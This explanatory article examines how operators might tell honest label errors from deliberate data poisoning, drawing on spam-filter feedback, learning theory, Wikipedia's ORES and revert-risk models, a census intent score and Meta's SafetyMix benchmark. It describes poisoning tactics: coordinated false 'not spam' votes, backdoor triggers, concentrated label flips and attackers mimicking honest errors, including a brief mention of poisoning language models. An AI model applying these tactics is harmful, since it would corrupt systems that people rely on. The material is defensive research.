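# Telling honest label errors from deliberate data poisoning in user-generated training data

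## Why a single record cannot show whether a wrong label is a mistake or an attack

Many machine-learning models train partly on what their users write, rate, flag and correct. Each of these actions can produce a training record, which pairs an input, such as an email, with a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". Wrong labels are called *label noise* when they come from slips, carelessness, ambiguity or honest disagreement, with no intent to harm the model. In *data poisoning*, someone deliberately adds or alters records to change what the model learns. Each record the attacker adds or alters is a *poisoned record*.

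A record mislabeled by mistake can be identical to one mislabeled as an attack. Operators want to tell the two apart because the remedies differ. They can often deal with honest errors by collecting more data or getting a second opinion on doubtful labels. An attack calls for closing accounts and discarding everything they submitted, and an operator who does that to honest users loses their good labels along with the bad ones.

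### A vote of "not spam"

A web mail service puts an email advertising cheap prescription drugs in a user's junk folder. The user clicks "not spam". The service keeps the message with its new label and later uses it to train its spam filter.

An honest user may mislabel a message because they misjudged it or actually wanted it. For *Shades of Gray* (2014), Isacenkova and Balzarotti spent six months studying how about 10,000 users at several companies handled quarantined mail, which other filters could not clearly classify as wanted or spam. Some users whitelisted messages from networks of hijacked computers that were selling drugs and pirated software. The researchers could not tell whether these users had failed to recognise the spam or were interested in the goods. Among campaigns where users took any action, they whitelisted even more messages from scam and phishing campaigns, an average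 of 2.25 per campaign, not far below the 2.9 for lawful commercial mailings.

In June 2010 Microsoft sued a group of alleged spammers. In *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, Scarrow (2010) wrote that the company alleged the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate by hand. A person hired to do this leaves the same record as a customer who wants cheap pills. The trade publication Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that an associate of the main defendant denied the messages were spam because many users had moved them from the junk folder to the inbox, while Microsoft considered those same votes part of the fraud.

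Even the account that submitted a label may be misleading. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large web mail provider and described spammers who used bots to vote "not spam" from accounts they had broken into. Such an account belongs to an ordinary user, so its history contains both the owner's votes and the spammer's.

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview from inside Google's anti-abuse work, describes advanced spammer groups that regularly report masses of spam as not spam to shift the boundary Gmail's filter has learned between good mail and bad. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The overview does not give the number of false reports or explain how Google established that they were hostile. Google presumably inferred this from their volume,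 since nothing in a single report could show whether it was a mistake or an attack.

The defences Bursztein recommends also avoid judging single reports. One is to cap the share of the training data that any small group of users or internet addresses can supply. Another is to run the new filter beside the old one on the same traffic and measure how much their results differ. Bursztein also advises launching a new filter only if it correctly classifies a curated collection of known attacks and normal mail. A small collection like this, with labels that people have checked and accept as correct, is called a *trusted set*. These measures limit the damage, which may be enough for some operators, but they don't determine which records to delete or whose account to close.

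### Kinds of noise and kinds of poisoning

How well a learner handles honest errors depends a good deal on how the errors are distributed. The survey *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, November 2026) classifies them by what the chance of an error depends on. Under *random* noise, every label has the same chance of flipping, as when a finger slips. Under *class-dependent* noise, the chance depends on the true label; users might mark wanted mail as spam more often than they mark spam as wanted. Under *input-dependent* noise, the chance varies with the item itself; a well-made phishing message fools more people than a crude one.

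User feedback is full of input-dependent errors, and the true label may not even exist. In *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, Chang, Yih and McCann (2008) examined messages that one reasonable user would call spam and another would call good. They found that even an optimal filter does poorly on this gray mail unless it takes each user's preferences into account. Isacenkova and Balzarotti cite a Hotmail estimate that gray mail accounted for 75% of all spam complaints in 2012. Much of what looks like error in such data may therefore be disagreement between users.

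Real noise of this sort is also harder to handle than random noise. Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, showed that noisy labels could harm or even break the best spam filters of the time. They then tried several ways of making the filters more robust, which worked when labels were flipped uniformly at random, but the natural errors of human users remained difficult to handle.

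*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts poisoning attacks by goal and by method. An attacker may want the model to perform badly overall, to err on particular inputs, or to have a *backdoor*, behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen feature, the *trigger*. A spam filter with a backdoor might work normally except that it lets through any message containing one odd phrase. Some attackers change only the label, some change only the input, and some change both. If they change only the input and leave the label correct, a search for wrong labels will not find the attack. A spammer who writes a message, sends it to accounts under their own control and votes on it there influences both the input and its label. Attacks can also be small, and with language models a small number of documents can be enough.

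Operators often describe a user's reliability with a *confusion matrix*, a table that gives, for each true label, how often the user (or a classifier) reports each possible label. Suppose two accounts each vote on 100 spam messages and 100 wanted ones, and each produces this matrix:

| True label | Reported "spam" | Reported "not spam" |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 90 | 10 |
| Wanted | 2 | 98 |

Two accounts can each cast ten wrong "not spam" votes for different reasons. One belongs to a careless person, whose wrong votes fall on ten unrelated campaigns. The other belongs to a spammer who votes honestly on everyone else's spam but casts all ten wrong votes for a single sender. The two accounts are equally reliable if we only count wrong votes, but they differ in where the errors fall, which matters a great deal in learning theory.

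### How much corruption a learner can tolerate

Diochnos distinguishes noise from poisoning by mechanism, not motive. Noise arises as the data are generated. Chance determines whether each record can be corrupted, and nobody fixes the total beforehand. A poisoner has a budget of records to add or alter and chooses which ones. If an adversary can corrupt records however they like, but only those selected by chance, the survey calls the result malicious noise rather than poisoning. This definition of poisoning is narrower than the everyday one, which depends on purpose, and the difference affects how to read the results below.

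Those results belong to the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning framework, in which the learner must, with high probability, produce a rule that is wrong on less than a fraction *e* of new, clean inputs. The question is how high the corruption rate can go before no learner can guarantee this.

| What happens to a corrupted record | Who picks the record | Limit | For *e* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
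| The label flips | Chance | Tolerable below 1/2 | 50% |
| An adversary sets the label | Chance | Tolerable below 1/2 | 50% |
| An adversary replaces input and label | Chance | Intolerable from *e*/(1 + *e*) | about 4.8% |
| An adversary flips the label | The adversary | Just over *e*/2 can ruin a standard learner | just over 2.5% |

Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed the model of random flips in the top row in 1988. Let *r* be the share of labels that flip. A rule with true error *e* disagrees with a noisy label if the rule is wrong and the label is intact, which has probability *e*(1 − *r*), or if the rule is right and the label has flipped, which has probability (1 − *e*)*r*. The sum is *r* + *e*(1 − 2*r*). As long as *r* stays below one half, this sum grows with *e*, so noise reduces the differences between rules but keeps their order, and the rule that is best on clean data still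 has the fewest disagreements on noisy data.

As label noise rises, a learner needs more records to tell a correct rule from a slightly wrong one. At 20% noise, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of the labels and a rule with 5% true error disagrees with 23%. At 40% noise, the figures are 40% and 41%, a gap of only one point. Diochnos gives a sufficient number of records, 2 ln(2*N*/*d*) / (*e*²(1 − 2*r*)²), for a learner that picks the best of *N* candidate rules and accepts a probability *d* of failure. With 1,000 candidate rules and both *e* and *d* at 5%, the formula gives about 23,500 records at 20% noise and about 212,000 at 40%. At 50% noise, no amount of data helps, because each label is equally likely to be right or wrong.

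The much lower limit of *e*/(1 + *e*) comes from Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. Diochnos proves it with a small construction that is easy to adapt to email. Suppose pharmacy advertisements make up 5% of all mail, and two candidate rules disagree only on these advertisements. The learner has to get them right, since misclassifying them would by itself produce a 5% error rate. An adversary is given 476 of 10,000 records at random and turns each into a pharmacy advertisement with the wrong label. Of the other 9,524 records, 5%, also 476, are correctly labeled pharmacy advertisements. The learner therefore sees 476 advertisements with each label. It would see the same data if the opposite rule were true and the adversary had reversed its labels, so no method can tell the two situations apart. Collecting more records doesn't help, because the labels remain evenly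 split.

Even when the malicious rate is just below the limit of *e*/(1 + *e*), learning takes many records. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that when the rate is Δ below that limit, any learner needs on the order of *e*/Δ² + *D*/Δ records, where *D* measures how rich the class of candidate rules is. Halving Δ roughly quadruples the first term.

The gap between 50% and 4.8% comes from the adversary's power to rewrite the input in the Kearns and Li setting, which lets it move all the corruption onto one spot where honest records are few. Malice alone does not explain the gap, because in the second row of the table an adversary decides each label with full knowledge of what came before, and the learner still copes with any rate below one half. It can do so because the records are picked at random and the adversary can only flip a label or leave it alone.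 Every label left alone helps the correct rule at least as much as any bad label hurts it.

An adversary can gain the same power by choosing which labels to flip. In Diochnos's example, the rules depend only on how many of an input's yes-or-no features are on, so the learner in effect takes a majority vote among the training records at each count. The adversary picks a set of counts that together cover slightly more than a share *e* of the data and flips just over half of the labels at each one. The learner then gets every input with those counts wrong. With 10,000 records and *e* at 5%, this takes a little over 250 flips. The same number of random flips would put about a dozen wrong labels among the 500 or so records with those counts, too few to change the majority. The attack also needs fewer corrupted records than the Kearns and Li attack, because each chosen flip removes a correct label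 as well as adding a wrong one.

Whether an adversary who can already rewrite records gains anything more by also picking them is a subtler matter, which Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, took up for learners with realistic computing time. If the learner must cope with any possible distribution of inputs, picking adds essentially nothing. If the distribution is fixed and known, the gap can be as large as one likes: for any factor, there are learning problems where the tolerable rate drops by that factor once the adversary picks the records. (This second result rests on a standard cryptographic assumption.)

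In their setting each input has one correct label, so if the same input appears with both labels, the learner knows that somebody tampered with at least one copy and has learned something about the adversary. A mail provider cannot rely on that clue, because two honest users who disagree about whether a newsletter is spam produce the same contradictory pair.

None of these theorems can be used to identify an attacker. Kearns and Li also had honest failures in mind, such as an occasionally faulty teacher or unreliable communication equipment, and they assumed worst-case errors because real failures can corrupt data unpredictably. Honest errors can also be concentrated. If most honest users who see a certain well-made scam take it for a real bank notice, their wrong labels will outnumber the correct ones for that scam, just as a poisoner's would. Concentrated errors are therefore dangerous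 whoever makes them, and their concentration is at best weak evidence of intent.

### Why the same flag can mean different things

An operator who cannot tell intent from a record can still estimate the probability that the record is poisoned. The *prior* is that probability before considering a new piece of evidence, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. If an attacker copies the mistakes that honest people make, in the same proportions, then any particular mistake is equally likely whether the wrong label is an honest error or an attack. Seeing which mistake was made therefore leaves the posterior equal to the prior.

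Poisoned records usually imitate honest errors imperfectly, so a detector can pick up some difference. Suppose a site has 100,000 records, of which 5,000 are honest errors and 100 are poisoned. Its detector flags 90% of the poisoned records, 10% of the honest errors and 1% of the clean records. Now suppose the number of poisoned records rises to 1,000 while the number of honest errors stays the same.

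| | Records, quiet period | Flags | Records, attack | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Honest errors | 5,000 | 500 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Clean | 94,900 | 949 | 94,000 | 940 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,539 | 100,000 | 2,340 |

A detector's *recall* is the share of truly bad records that it flags, and its *precision* is the share of flagged records that are truly bad. If "bad" means poisoned, recall is 90% in both periods, but precision is about 6% in the quiet period and about 38% during the attack. Precision is higher during the attack only because the prior is 1% rather than 0.1%. The detector is no better, since a flag multiplies the odds that a record is poisoned by about 62 in both periods.

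Most of the wrong flags in the quiet period fall on clean records because there are so many of them. Ramachandran and colleagues reported that their method found 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%. Among 100 million honest accounts, even that low rate would wrongly flag 170,000. Rare mistakes by honest users add up in the same way. Isacenkova and Balzarotti estimated the chance that a given user whitelists a given spam message at 0.0005%, which over a billion messages comes to about 5,000 honest votes for spam.

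The example also shows the problem with a fixed prior. An operator who sets it at 0.1% in the quiet period and keeps it during the attack will read every flag as a 6% chance of poisoning, when the right figure is 38%. One who sets the prior during the attack and doesn't lower it after the attackers leave will overestimate the chance of poisoning and treat honest users as suspects. Even the starting value is hard to get right, because hardly any dataset records why somebody entered a wrong label.

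So the prior should be updated, both for the whole site and for each user. Take a user who starts with a 0.1% chance of being hostile, and assume for simplicity that a hostile user sends only poisoned records. One flagged record raises the probability to 6%, and a second in a row raises it to about 79%. These figures assume that each flag is new evidence and that the alternative to a hostile user is an average honest one. Someone who gets every label wrong through carelessness draws flags on 10% of their records, against 90% for the attacker, so each flag favours hostility over such carelessness by 9 to 1 instead of 62 to 1. A user with an odd but stable taste in mail may also make the same "mistake" for years, and counting each repetition as new evidence would eventually lead to the false conclusion that they are hostile.

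### When honest users change

A moving prior has to follow changes in attackers, but honest people change too. *Drift* is a change over time in the data, or in the relation between inputs and correct labels. Isacenkova and Balzarotti give the everyday example of newsletters that people once asked for but no longer want. The honest label for the same mail has changed from "not spam" to "spam" since last year.

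Honest labels can also look like an attack. Suppose a ticket seller's messages have gone to the junk folder for years, mostly with good reason. Then a popular tour goes on sale, and within a week thousands of people mark their booking confirmations as "not spam". Their votes arrive in a burst, agree with one another and contradict the old model, as a campaign of false "not spam" reports would. Trusting the old model over the users would usually be reasonable. *Spam filter evaluation with imprecise ground truth* reports that user feedback contains more errors than the best filters make, even filters trained on that same feedback. There are only two labels, so when such a filter and a user disagree, the user is more often wrong. But this rule fails when users' habits change, as they do here.

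Suppose the ticket buyers appear in the quiet period of the example, so that 2,000 of the 94,900 clean records now contradict the old model. Suppose also that the detector, which relies on such contradictions, flags 90% of them. Those records now produce 1,800 flags instead of 20, raising the total from 1,539 to 3,319, well above the 2,340 of the real attack. There are still 100 poisoned records, so their share of the flags falls from about 6% to under 3%. An operator who treats a surge in flags as a sign of attack would raise the prior when it should stay the same.

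Gmail's defences have the same problem. Comparing the new filter with the old one shows a large change in either case. A trusted set helps only while its labels are current. If somebody checked them before the tour went on sale, a filter that has correctly learned the new habit will fail the test.

Any method that updates its estimates also needs a *forgetting rate*, the speed at which it discounts old evidence. With fast forgetting, the estimates adjust quickly when honest users change, but an attacker can clear their record by behaving well for a few weeks. Slow forgetting preserves the attacker's history, but it also counts an honest user's outdated labels against them for longer and leaves a hijacked account with its owner's good reputation until enough new votes outweigh it.

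## Judging intent in Wikipedia edits and census records

Wikipedia is one of the few places where people have labelled intent on a large scale. Anyone can change an article, and changes go live without review. Volunteers called patrollers look for harmful edits and *revert* (undo) them. Some of these edits are vandalism, but others come from well-meaning newcomers who break a rule they have never heard of. Patrollers want to treat these newcomers differently from vandals.

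*ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) describes the Objective Revision Evaluation Service (ORES), which tried to help people judge the intent behind Wikipedia edits. It ran on the servers of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, and typically scored an edit in about a second. One classifier, "damaging", predicted whether an edit harmed the article, and another, "goodfaith", predicted whether the editor had meant to help. An edit that was both damaging and in good faith would be Wikipedia's version of an honest error.

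### What a good-faith label records

Most of the labels came from a tool called Wiki Labels. Volunteers requested a batch of edits, looked at what each one changed and answered both questions on a form. The tool hid the editor's identity so that labellers would not mark down newcomers. *model_card_toolkit test* (ACraze, 2021) lists a set of about 20,000 edits from 2015 for the English goodfaith model. Some of ORES's training labels involved no human judgment, because the developers assumed that edits by established editors were not damaging (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020, *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*).

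The volunteers could only infer an editor's intent from how the edit looked, and they did not always agree. Wiki Labels gave each edit to a single person. In *Wikibench*, Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024) had a group of Wikipedians relabel 90 of these edits, with room for discussion. The group disagreed with the original labeller about intent on 18 edits and about damage on 27. Five other Wikipedians then judged the 33 disputed edits afresh and mostly agreed with the group. The 90 edits may not be typical, but disagreement about intent on one edit in five is high for labels used as correct answers when training a model.

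The study's participants also wrote a definition of good faith. An edit qualifies if it is "reasonably plausible" that the editor wanted to improve the article, and good faith is the default until there is a concrete reason to suspect otherwise. This default suits a community that wants to keep its newcomers, but it causes a problem when the labels are used as training data. If a vandal changes a date by one year and keeps the formatting tidy, the edit will probably be labeled "damaging" and "good faith". The labels therefore identify edits that look malicious, and a careful attacker's edits end up among the honest examples.

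### How accurate the two classifiers were

The English models used 24 features, according to *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019), including swearwords and informal language, properties of the page and the edit, and facts about the editor, such as whether they had an account and how old it was. ORES scored one edit at a time and did not judge editors by their whole record.

Halfaker and Geiger give the results of the English damaging model on 19,445 labelled edits:

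| Label | Flagged as damaging | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging | 412 | 331 |
| Not damaging | 713 | 17,989 |

The model caught 55% of the damaging edits, and a little over a third of its flags were right. With a looser cutoff it caught 75%, at a precision of just over 20%, and patrollers had to read only about 12% of all edits. That precision is acceptable when a person checks every flag. On Spanish Wikipedia, a volunteer built a bot that automatically reverted edits whenever their ORES damaging score passed a cutoff. The cutoff was too low. Confused editors asked why ORES rated their work poorly, and the community shut the bot down.

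The published figures for the goodfaith model are high but less informative, because they don't show how well it recognises bad faith. *Help:New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters*, a guide for patrollers, reports about 99% precision and well over 90% recall for the filters for good edits and good faith. It attributes these scores to how common good edits are. Only about one in 20 edits on English Wikipedia has problems, so a filter that called every edit good would be right about 95% of the time.

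The AUC is a better measure for this purpose. It is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. In one test, the English goodfaith model scored 0.896 and the damaging model 0.901. Without the account's age and registration status, the scores fell to 0.841 and 0.818. So some of the models' performance came from information about the editor, which Wiki Labels hid from the labellers by design. In Bayesian terms, the models had learned a different prior for each group of editors.

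To find honest mistakes, patrollers need to use the damaging and good-faith classifiers together, and evidence on how well this works is limited. Halfak (2017), in *Lack of intersection between damaging & goodfaith for English Wikipedia*, investigated a complaint from the team building the filters. The team had searched for edits that were both "likely" damaging (a cutoff set for 60% precision) and "very likely" in good faith (a cutoff set for 99.5%), and found none. Looser cutoffs returned some edits. Halfak read 30 of these and found that 19 were damaging in some way, which puts the true share between 44% and 80%. Halfak reported only on damage, so we don't know how many of the 19 were honest mistakes.

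The empty result probably means that the two models had learned much the same thing. If the most clearly damaging edits are also the most clearly malicious, few edits will score very high for both damage and good faith. The cases an operator would want to separate are the doubtful ones in the middle, where both scores are uncertain.

English was also one of the better cases. In *Investigate srwiki goodfaith model, why is it so bad?*, a ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, the project's public issue tracker, developers discuss an unusable Serbian goodfaith model and plan to review the edits labelled as bad faith. A similar ticket, *Why is jawiki's goodfaith model so bad?* (2019), concerns a Japanese model that was not useful enough to deploy.

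### Predicting reverts instead of intent

Wikimedia has since stopped retraining the ORES edit models and turned to *revert-risk* models, which predict whether another editor will revert an edit. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* covers their rollout to language editions that never had damaging or goodfaith models. The new models need no labelling campaign because every wiki already records its reverts. But their predictions don't indicate intent, since patrollers revert honest mistakes as well as vandalism.

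In *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023), Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues trained one such model on edits in 47 languages from the first half of 2022. They tested it on about 1.1 million edits from the following week. The table compares it with ORES in the languages both cover. It also includes a version of the new model that doesn't use information about the editor.

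| | ORES | Revert-risk | Revert-risk without editor information |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all edits | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Precision at 75% recall, all edits | 22% | 28% | 20% |
| AUC, anonymous edits | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Precision at 75% recall, anonymous edits | 31% | 43% | 42% |
| Flag rate of anonymous edits relative to registered ones | 20.0 | 9.5 | 3.1 |

Testing on later edits is better than testing on a random share of the same data used for training. Triedman and Bazira (2023) describe the latter kind of test for the ORES model on Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, with hand labels that were several years old. Such a test cannot reveal drift, because the training and test edits come from the same period. Testing on a single week of later edits doesn't reveal much drift either, and Trokhymovych and colleagues list changes over time among the things they did not study. It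 is therefore unknown how quickly their model loses accuracy when honest editors change their habits.

The comparison also favours the new model because it treats reverts as the correct labels, while ORES learned from volunteers' judgments. Kuo and colleagues tested models against Wikipedians' judgments instead. In their main study, 12 Wikipedians labelled 757 edits. On the labels for damage, ORES scored an AUC of 0.84 and a revert-risk model (a simpler, language-agnostic version, not the one in the table) scored 0.79. The sample is small and the participants chose most of the edits themselves, but the result suggests that the ranking depends on whether models are tested against reverts or people's judgments.

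Another weakness of reverts as labels is that vandals can make them too. Kuo and colleagues found an edit that removed vandalism, which the vandal then kept reverting. The revert-risk model correctly flagged the repair as likely to be reverted. A model trained on such data can learn to flag the people who remove vandalism. To address this problem, Trokhymovych and colleagues removed from their data any revert that the next edit reversed. This handles open edit wars but would miss a hostile revert that nobody noticed. Revert labels make it easy to retrain a model when honest behaviour changes, but they also give attackers a way to poison it.

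*Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) presents a newer revert-risk system for Wikidata and tests it on a sample that experts had judged, which partly addresses the worry about labels. It also warns that attackers could use the open code and data to design edits that escape detection.

### Errors against anonymous and new editors

Soon after ORES launched, users complained that it was too hard on anonymous editors. Halfaker and Geiger tested this by rescoring the same edits as if anonymous or newly registered editors had made them. The classifier then in use, a linear support vector machine, flagged nearly all of them as damaging. Its replacement, which combines many small decision trees, could still distinguish damaging edits from harmless ones, but the editor's identity still affected its scores. In one example, the estimated chance of damage rose from 6.1% to 8.8% when the editor was changed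 to anonymous.

The last row of the table shows how much of this bias remains. ORES flagged anonymous edits at 20 times the rate of registered ones, but patrollers reverted them at only 7.9 times the rate. The new model flags them at 9.5 times the rate, much closer to the patrollers' ratio. The editor's anonymity is still the model's most influential feature, and a rule that flags every anonymous edit and nothing else reaches an AUC of 0.75.

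Despite its lower ratio, the new model seems to flag more surviving anonymous edits than ORES does at a cutoff of 0.5. Trokhymovych and colleagues tested both models at that cutoff on equal numbers of reverted and surviving anonymous edits. The new model was right 55% of the time and ORES 57%. Together with the published F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, these figures imply that the new model flagged more than 80% of the surviving edits and ORES about 60%. The ratio seems to have fallen mainly because the new model flags far more registered editors. Patrollers can choose a stricter cutoff, and the new model ranks anonymous edits better, but the fairness figure is misleading by itself.

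Leaving out the editor's identity reduces the ratio to about 3. Across all edits, the model's precision at 75% recall drops from 28% to 20%. Its performance among anonymous edits barely changes, which makes sense because knowing that an editor is anonymous cannot help distinguish one anonymous edit from another.

The real ratio of 7.9 is also a biased target, because it reflects decisions by patrollers who look harder at editors they don't know. TeBlunthuis and colleagues found that when 23 language editions showed ORES flags to patrollers, flagged edits drew more reverts. The effect was strongest for established editors, whose mistakes patrollers would otherwise have been more likely to overlook. So a biased model can apparently make people's decisions less biased.

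No comparable measurement of the revert-risk models exists for newcomers who have accounts. *Machine learning models/Proposed/Language-agnostic revert risk*, Wikimedia's model card for the language-agnostic version, warns that the model may be biased against both new and anonymous editors. It recommends the multilingual model for anonymous edits in the languages that model covers.

### Three errors in a census table

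A bank or employer that finds odd values in its application forms usually has no volunteers to judge them. *Towards Identifying Intent of Data Errors* (Abdelmaksoud, Rieck and Abedjan, 2025) proposes a way to estimate intent without intent labels. It focuses on people who falsify records to change how a system treats a person or group, and leaves out attacks meant to damage the model.

Their example uses Adult Income, a public set of US census records on which researchers train models to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The authors trained such a model and then changed some of the records by hand:

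| Person | Change | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Repair worker, 35 | Capital gains from 2635 to 6235 | Flips to over $50,000 |
| Protective-services worker, 41 | Occupation to tech support | Flips to over $50,000 |
| Service worker, 23 | Education from high school to doctorate, the matching education code from 9 to 16, country from Mexico to United States | Stays at $50,000 or less |

The first change looks like a typo because two digits are swapped. The second looks deliberate, because people rarely write down the wrong job by accident and someone benefits from this change. The third is the most elaborate but achieves nothing.

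The size of an error is a poor guide to intent here. Someone who wants to cross a threshold has every reason to make the smallest change that works, and swapped digits are easy to explain as a typo. Large errors can be innocent, for instance when people misunderstand what a field means. An error's effect on the model's prediction is no better a guide, because whether the prediction flips depends on how close the record already was to the model's boundary, which the person filling in the form usually can't see. An honest slip can flip the prediction if the record was close to the boundary, and the person with the invented doctorate may have been trying to cheat and failed because their record was too far from it.

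Knowing that someone deliberately entered false data does not establish that they were hostile. Abdelmaksoud and colleagues classify an error as intentional when people hide their ethnicity to avoid discrimination, or enter zero for blood pressure because they consider it private. Wikipedia's volunteers would probably call both good faith. The census proposal is meant to determine whether an error was deliberate, while the Wikipedia labels record whether the person seemed to mean well.

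### An intent score without labels

The proposed system takes a list of errors that some other tool has already found. It gives each error *e* an intent score *I*(*e*) between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the error is more likely to be deliberate. A separate score measures how much the error changed the model's prediction. The intent score is a weighted sum of signals:

*I*(*e*) = *w*₁*h*₁(*e*) + *w*₂*h*₂(*e*) + … + *w*ₖ*h*ₖ(*e*)

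Each *h* is one signal and each *w* its weight. The paper lists nine signals, and these five carry most of the idea:

- **Incentive:** would a false value in this field benefit the person, as a higher income does on a loan application?
- **Impact:** how much would the prediction change if the value were corrected?
- **Rarity:** how unusual is the value for this field?
- **Effort:** how small a change was enough to get a different outcome? A tiny change with a large effect is suspicious.
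- **Consistency:** does the value fit other entries for the same person, or for similar people?

Judging intent also depends on whether the person had the opportunity to falsify the field. Applicants enter their own job title and working hours, but a credit score or tax number comes from elsewhere, so an error there is more likely to come from a fault in the data pipeline.

Consistency checks help catch clumsy tampering. In another part of the example, the authors lower the education codes of four married Filipino men to 5 but leave their degrees unchanged. All four predictions drop to $50,000 or less. A simple check would find the contradiction between a bachelor's degree and a code of 5, but it would not show whether sabotage or a software bug was the cause.

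Some of the nine signals contradict each other. Under effort, a small change that flips the prediction is suspicious, but under similarity to the true value, a small change suggests a slip. If the swapped digits score 0.9 for effort and 0.1 for similarity, and the other signals are ignored, equal weights give an intent score of 0.5. Weighting effort three times as heavily as similarity raises the score to 0.7, and reversing those weights lowers it to 0.3. The verdict depends on the weights, and there are no labelled cases from which to learn them.

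Abdelmaksoud and colleagues plan to adjust the weights through feedback. A signal would gain weight if it behaved consistently across similar errors, and lose weight if it dominated the score without leading to corrections that improve the model's results. They hope this will let the system adapt as data and tactics change. But neither rule measures intent. A badly worded question produces the same honest error repeatedly, and correcting honest typos also improves a model. The reweighting might well converge on errors that affect the model's results, regardless of who made them or why.

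It is not yet known whether the score can tell accidental errors from strategic ones, because the paper is a research plan and reports no accuracy results. It states that no dedicated dataset for intent exists. The authors plan to insert both kinds of error into four public datasets, including Adult Income, and test whether the score distinguishes them. They acknowledge that simulated cheating may not resemble real cheating. They do not appear to have published any results in 2026.

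The hardest case in the paper is an attacker who has full access to the data and the system. Such a person can copy the typical patterns, ranges and frequencies of honest mistakes, and the paper concedes that most of its signals would then fail. For such ambiguous cases, it proposes a graded score instead of a yes or no.

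## Careless and hostile chatbot users in Meta's SafetyMix test

When researchers have no record of users' real intent, they can simulate users and decide in advance how each one mislabels data. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) did this at Meta in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. Their benchmark, SafetyMix, tests how well a classifier learns to recognise unsafe chat messages when some of the users labelling them are unreliable. Meta had just launched BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot it hoped to improve with user feedback.

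In each run, half the users are "helpers", who label every message correctly, and the other half are "trolls" of a single type. The test therefore uses the same classifier and filters for careless and hostile users.

### The simulated users

The test uses 30,000 messages that crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, wrote for an earlier study. About 10% are unsafe. Half of the messages are ordinary, and in the other half the workers tried to fool a classifier, for instance with an insult that contains no rude words.

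| User | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary | All correct |
| Standard troll | Ordinary | 80% flipped |
| Master troll | Difficult | 80% flipped |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary | 80% replaced by a random label |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and difficult | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and difficult | Always "unsafe" |
| Gaslight troll | Difficult and unsafe | Always "safe" |

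Despite the name, a lazy troll produces label noise, like someone who clicks without reading. A random label is right half the time, so about 40% of a lazy troll's labels are wrong, compared with 80% of a standard troll's. Lazy trolls corrupt about 20% of all the training labels and standard trolls about 40%, so a difference in damage may come entirely from the number of wrong labels rather than from intent.

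Standard trolls don't choose which labels to flip either. Their attack is Angluin and Laird's random noise at a high rate, except that it all comes from the same accounts. Gaslight trolls are closer to Kearns and Li's adversary, who concentrates corruption where correct labels are rare.

Each run has 200 training messages, about ten per user, and 24 validation messages for choosing the settings and deciding when to stop training. Ju and colleagues kept the numbers small to make the task hard enough. They measured errors on 1,000 clean messages, 900 safe and 100 unsafe, and gave the two classes equal weight, so a classifier that labels every message safe would have an error rate of 50%.

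### Filtering by message and by user

The removal filters share a procedure:

1. Split the training messages into several parts. Hide one part, train a classifier on the rest and use it to predict the hidden labels. Repeat this for every part.
2. Compare each prediction with the user's label. A disagreement suggests that the label may be wrong.
3. Remove the suspicious records and train a new classifier on what is left.
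4. Use the new classifier to clean the validation messages, then train the final one.

*Per-example removal* drops each record whose label disagrees with the prediction. *Per-user removal* drops all records from any user whose share of disagreements is above a threshold. The combined method applies per-user removal first and then per-example removal to the remaining records, so its threshold for users can be more lenient.

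A fourth filter, the soft score, never judges a user as a whole. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the classifier gives to the user's label for message *x*, and let *g*(*x*) be the average of *f* over the same user's other messages. Then

score(*x*) = *α* *f*(*x*) + (1 − *α*) *g*(*x*)

and the filter removes records that score below a cutoff. Suppose a user marks a message "safe" and the classifier gives that label a probability of 40%. With *α* at 0.5, the record scores 0.65 if the user's other records average 0.9, and 0.35 if they average 0.3. A cutoff of 0.5 keeps the record in the first case and drops it in the second. The user's other records work roughly as a prior here, although the score is not a true probability.

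### What the filters achieved

The table gives the error rates of the final classifiers. "Perfect removal" uses the simulation's own knowledge of who the trolls are.

| | Helpers only | Standard trolls | Lazy trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Per-example removal | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Combined | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
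| Soft score | 4% | 15% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

The combined method also had the lowest error rates with master, safe and unsafe trolls, at 10% or 11%, compared with 21% to 29% without a filter.

User history helps against standard trolls because their errors are concentrated. Overall, 40% of the labels are wrong, but trolls mislabel 80% of their records and helpers mislabel none. The classifier also makes mistakes, especially after learning from corrupted labels, so a single disagreement with a user's label is weak evidence. Averaging over ten records from the same user cancels out some of those mistakes.

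User history adds no measurable benefit against lazy trolls, because the combined method reaches the same 8% as per-example removal. About 60% of a lazy troll's labels are right, so removing the user entirely discards more good labels than bad ones, which is a serious loss with only 200 messages.

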